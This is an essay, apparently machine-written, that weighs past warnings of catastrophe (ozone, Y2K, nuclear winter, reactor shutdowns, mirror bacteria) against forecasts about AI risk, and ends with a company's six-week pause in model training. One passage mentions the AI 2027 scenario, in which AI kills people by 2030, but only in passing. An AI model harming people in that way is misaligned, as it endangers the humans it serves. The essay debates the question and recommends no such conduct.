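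Survivorship bias makes the list of failed extinction forecasts weaker evidence that the danger was small than it looks. Nobody would be alive to discuss a forecast of extinction that came true, so every past one we can discuss must have failed, whether the danger was negligible or large. Forecasts of smaller disasters are more informative because people could have survived to see them come true. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions would still have been alive to confirm that he was right.

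How much the record counts against the forecasters also depends on how confident they were. If six independent dangers each had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving all six would be 0.9^6, or 53%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 1.6%. Surviving all six is therefore strong evidence against people who said disaster was nearly certain, but very little evidence against those who put the chance at one in ten. Some of the cases also remain open, because nuclear weapons still exist and the climate is still warming.

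In discussing nuclear winter, Landau-Taylor says that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 vanished from the upper atmosphere faster than the models predicted. It did, but in a 2019 *Science* study, Pengfei Yu and colleagues also found that sunlight had warmed the soot and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. The theory of nuclear winter depends on that effect. The fires suggest that a nuclear winter might be shorter than some models imply, but they don't show that the fear was baseless.

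### Ozone and the millennium bug

The ozone layer is the clearest case of a warning that people heeded. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then gives up that oxygen and can react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

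The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while manufacturers complained that the science was speculative. In 1985 British researchers reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no one had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, shortly before scientists published the aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic loss to chlorine. Every country has since ratified the treaty, and the magazine Geographical reports that over 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers are no longer produced.

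The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Single years prove little, and the WMO (2025) acknowledged that natural causes partly explained a mild year in 2024. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year and two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. The recovery therefore does not show that Molina and Rowland exaggerated.

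Industry invented the substitutes for CFCs, but laws and a treaty gave it the reason to sell them, so Landau-Taylor is only partly right to list CFCs among the problems that "the normal operation of industry" solved. The ozone case therefore supports both warning about technology and being fairly optimistic about it. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI because scientists could test the chemistry, a few companies made most of the gases, and a different gas could usually do the same job.

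People still disagree about whether the millennium bug, or Y2K, was a real danger averted by action, like ozone depletion, or a mistaken forecast, like Ehrlich's famines. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong when the date came, but a few failures show that the fault was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

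The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. Countries and small businesses that had done little beforehand had few serious problems, and organizations could have repaired minor systems after they failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late had fewer old computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Both sides could be right, because repairing the software of banks and power companies was probably worth the money, but checking every office computer probably wasn't.

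The evidence about what would have happened without precautions is stronger for ozone than for Y2K. Researchers tested the mechanism of ozone depletion in the atmosphere itself, while the best evidence on Y2K is an untidy comparison between countries. In both cases, the lack of a disaster is by itself almost no evidence that the precautions were needed.

### Forecasts about AI from both sides

Anyone who holds failed alarms against people who worry should also hold failed reassurances against people who don't. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, an exchange published in 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared attitudes to AI with attitudes to Covid. He wrote that in February 2020 serious people were expected to explain why the alarming curve would not continue, and that by March the same people were buying supplies. He thought the February attitude was often right, as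 with Y2K and the many outbreaks that died out.

Gary Marcus had found that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, failed at simple tasks such as adding one trophy to two. Scott Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote in that exchange, "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that enormous amounts of text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. Alexander pointed out in October 2026 that GPT-4 could add two and one, and that later models could do much harder problems.

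Pinker gave another example in *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (Harvard Gazette, February 2023). He had told ChatGPT that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and asked whether she was alive at noon. It replied that it had no information. For 25 years he had opened his psychology course by showing students that AI lacked common sense, and he was relieved that he could still do so. Later models had no trouble with questions like this. By November 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions about world events.

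Alexander is less than fair about the 2023 interview, though. He accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at every stage, that AI would become more intelligent, and quotes him as saying "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker's sentence continued, "but it will improve." Pinker was wrong about the speed, at least on one prominent measure. The evaluator METR reported in 2025 that the length of software task the best models could complete had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. His other prediction, that machines would probably always exceed people at some things and not at others, hasn't failed yet.

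People who fear AI have made bad forecasts too. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, pointed out in 2022 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, when he was about 20, wrote that he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause extinction by default. *AI 2027* named 2027 as the most likely year for AI to reach human-level general ability, though its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. In his November essay, Pinker cites the 2027 date and notes that it was then six weeks away. But the killing in the scenario he quotes takes place in 2030, so it is too early to call the scenario a failure.

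Experts not strongly associated with pessimism or optimism have a mixed record of predicting AI progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 article in Asterisk, compares AI milestones with the dates that experts had predicted. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than predicted, and school history essays in 2023, as predicted. It outperformed experts at answering easy factual questions one year later than predicted.

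Pinker's record is a good reason to discount his doubts about what AI will be able to do. It is a weaker reason to discount his doubts that capable AI would be dangerous, because his arguments about motives and human control don't depend on models staying weak. Likewise, Alexander was right that the models would keep improving, but no one has yet tested his forecasts of what very capable models would do to people.

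### Deaths from closing nuclear reactors

Precaution can kill people, and the best measurements of this come from nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that higher electricity prices after Japan's nuclear shutdown, which followed the Fukushima accident, caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities. Prices rose by different amounts across Japan because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate how far higher prices cut electricity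 use. They then found that cold weather became deadlier where prices had risen more, presumably because people heated their homes less.

Those cities hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the national total would be about 4,600 deaths, not counting any from the extra air pollution. The paper cites an estimate of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. These figures don't quite settle whether Japan should have kept its reactors running, because the shutdown might have prevented another accident. But that accident would have had to be likely, or far deadlier than Fukushima, to outweigh the deaths from the shutdown.

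Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of the Fukushima accident and two more by the end of 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict each plant's output under different conditions, then estimated what the plants would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

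The 2019 version of the paper estimated that air pollution from the extra fossil fuel killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. One of the higher estimates of Chernobyl's effect on Europe is 16,000 eventual deaths. At 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would prevent as many deaths as they caused only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had a disaster that deadly about every fifteen years.

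These studies are strong evidence for Andreessen's and Deutsch's complaint that precaution harms people. But nobody thought a power station could cause human extinction, so the reactor closures were a failure of ordinary safety policy, not of work on existential risk. A government that had compared risks across technologies, as Bostrom and others recommend, might well have kept the reactors and closed the coal plants. The lesson for AI is to ask what people will use instead, and who will go without, before restricting anything.

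### Whether fear makes people act

Pinker worries that talk of doom makes people give up. The largest body of evidence on frightening messages comes mostly from health campaigns. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and the average person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired.

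Other psychologists disagree about that last point. In a stricter analysis from 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues concluded that threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about them. A smoker can stop smoking, but a reader warned that a laboratory may kill everyone has no equally obvious next step.

Climate change is a closer comparison. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message full of gloomy facts increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by about 12 percentage points. None of the messages got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less.

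Experiments give little support to Pinker's fear of mass fatalism or to the hope that frightening people will produce a movement. Fear helps a message spread, which fits the enormous audience for Coxon's posts, but people seem to take on a difficult task only if they believe it will help.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Governments can also overreact, and one of the field's own papers shows how far they might go. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom developed his image of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. He hypothesised that continued technological advances will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of global output lasting over a decade, so most cases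 would not be existential.

The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to stop states from harming one another or to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

If one person in ten million would use a doomsday weapon, then 830 people in a world of 8.3 billion would use one. Such a weapon would therefore be fatal if everyone could make it in a kitchen. Bostrom also describes weapons that would give an advantage to whichever state struck first, and technologies that do a little damage with each use but that billions of people would be tempted to use.

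Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world include much stronger global government and surveillance close enough to stop a crime during its preparation, such as the "freedom tag". He presents these as what such a world would need, and lists their dangers. The economist Bryan Caplan had described the main danger, lasting totalitarianism, in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Past totalitarian regimes weakened partly because their leaders died and because their subjects could see that life was better abroad. A world government with good surveillance would have no foreign rivals, so it might last indefinitely. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

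Universal surveillance could therefore easily add more existential risk than it removed. Much narrower measures would also help. If a weapon required materials or skills that only 10,000 people had, the expected number of willing users would fall from 830 to 0.001. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without watching anyone's home. Buterin's defensive acceleration is another attempt to protect people without controlling them. Neither approach would be enough against Bostrom's hardest case, a weapon that needs no scarce materials or skills, but no one has shown that such a weapon is possible.

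### Reforms that followed nuclear scares

Alarm has also produced some cheap and useful reforms. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used a pair of teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand than phone calls. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship.

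In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a young American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. Their alarm led President Kennedy to order locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The devices, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Military commanders resisted at first because they feared a lock might stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the codes little protection against an unauthorised launch. The air force denied his account.

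The American false alarms led to more technical changes. After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD built a separate centre for testing software. After the one in June 1980, engineers changed the routine test message so it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added checks for transmission errors. These repairs removed the causes of both alarms at little cost, and few people would call it pessimistic to have made them.

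In The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, the journalist Marc Ambinder argues that Able Archer helped convince President Reagan that he had to take charge of preventing nuclear war himself. This would be the largest benefit, but it is also the hardest to prove, because other events at about the same time may also have influenced him. Officials told Reagan that even a winnable nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people, and he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably warmer speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles.

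Fear was only part of this. Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and the treaty would have been very unlikely without Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to act. If Miles is right that Soviet leaders never expected an attack in 1983, one of Reagan's reasons was mistaken. The alarm may have led to good decisions anyway, but the mistaken belief in a missile gap did harm, and leaders who fear the wrong thing presumably do worse on average.

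### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about a hypothetical organism, the mirror bacterium. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss one whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

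The scientists published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article. They thought that building a mirror organism would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards one after learning of the danger.

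Researchers responded to the warning fairly quickly, meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss which research to restrict. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image proteins, replied in *Nature* that a whole mirror bacterium is still very far off, and warned against restricting work on individual molecules. Such molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who issued the warning had also wanted to leave most of that research unrestricted, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close to a living cell researchers should go.

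Mirror bacteria are probably the best example of what dedicated attention can do. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) helped pay for the investigation, and no regulator was responsible for a hazard that nobody had built. Not making the organism would sacrifice little medical benefit, since almost all of that benefit comes from separate molecules. If scientists never make it, no one may ever learn whether it would have been deadly, and a future critic could list it among the predicted catastrophes that never happened.

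### Six weeks at Anthropic

Stopping is much harder when an industry has already invested heavily. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to give staff time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research would continue, and as an experiment Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

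In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is much shorter than the delay itself, but one company's delay does not stop its rivals, and Anthropic's own smaller experiments will continue in the meantime.

The harm to everyone else is also small. If a year's delay to AI's benefits would cause a million deaths, three days would cause about 8,000. Anthropic's delay would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by just over one in a million. Three extra days are unlikely to matter much by themselves, so nearly all the benefit would have to come from what Anthropic's staff fix before January.
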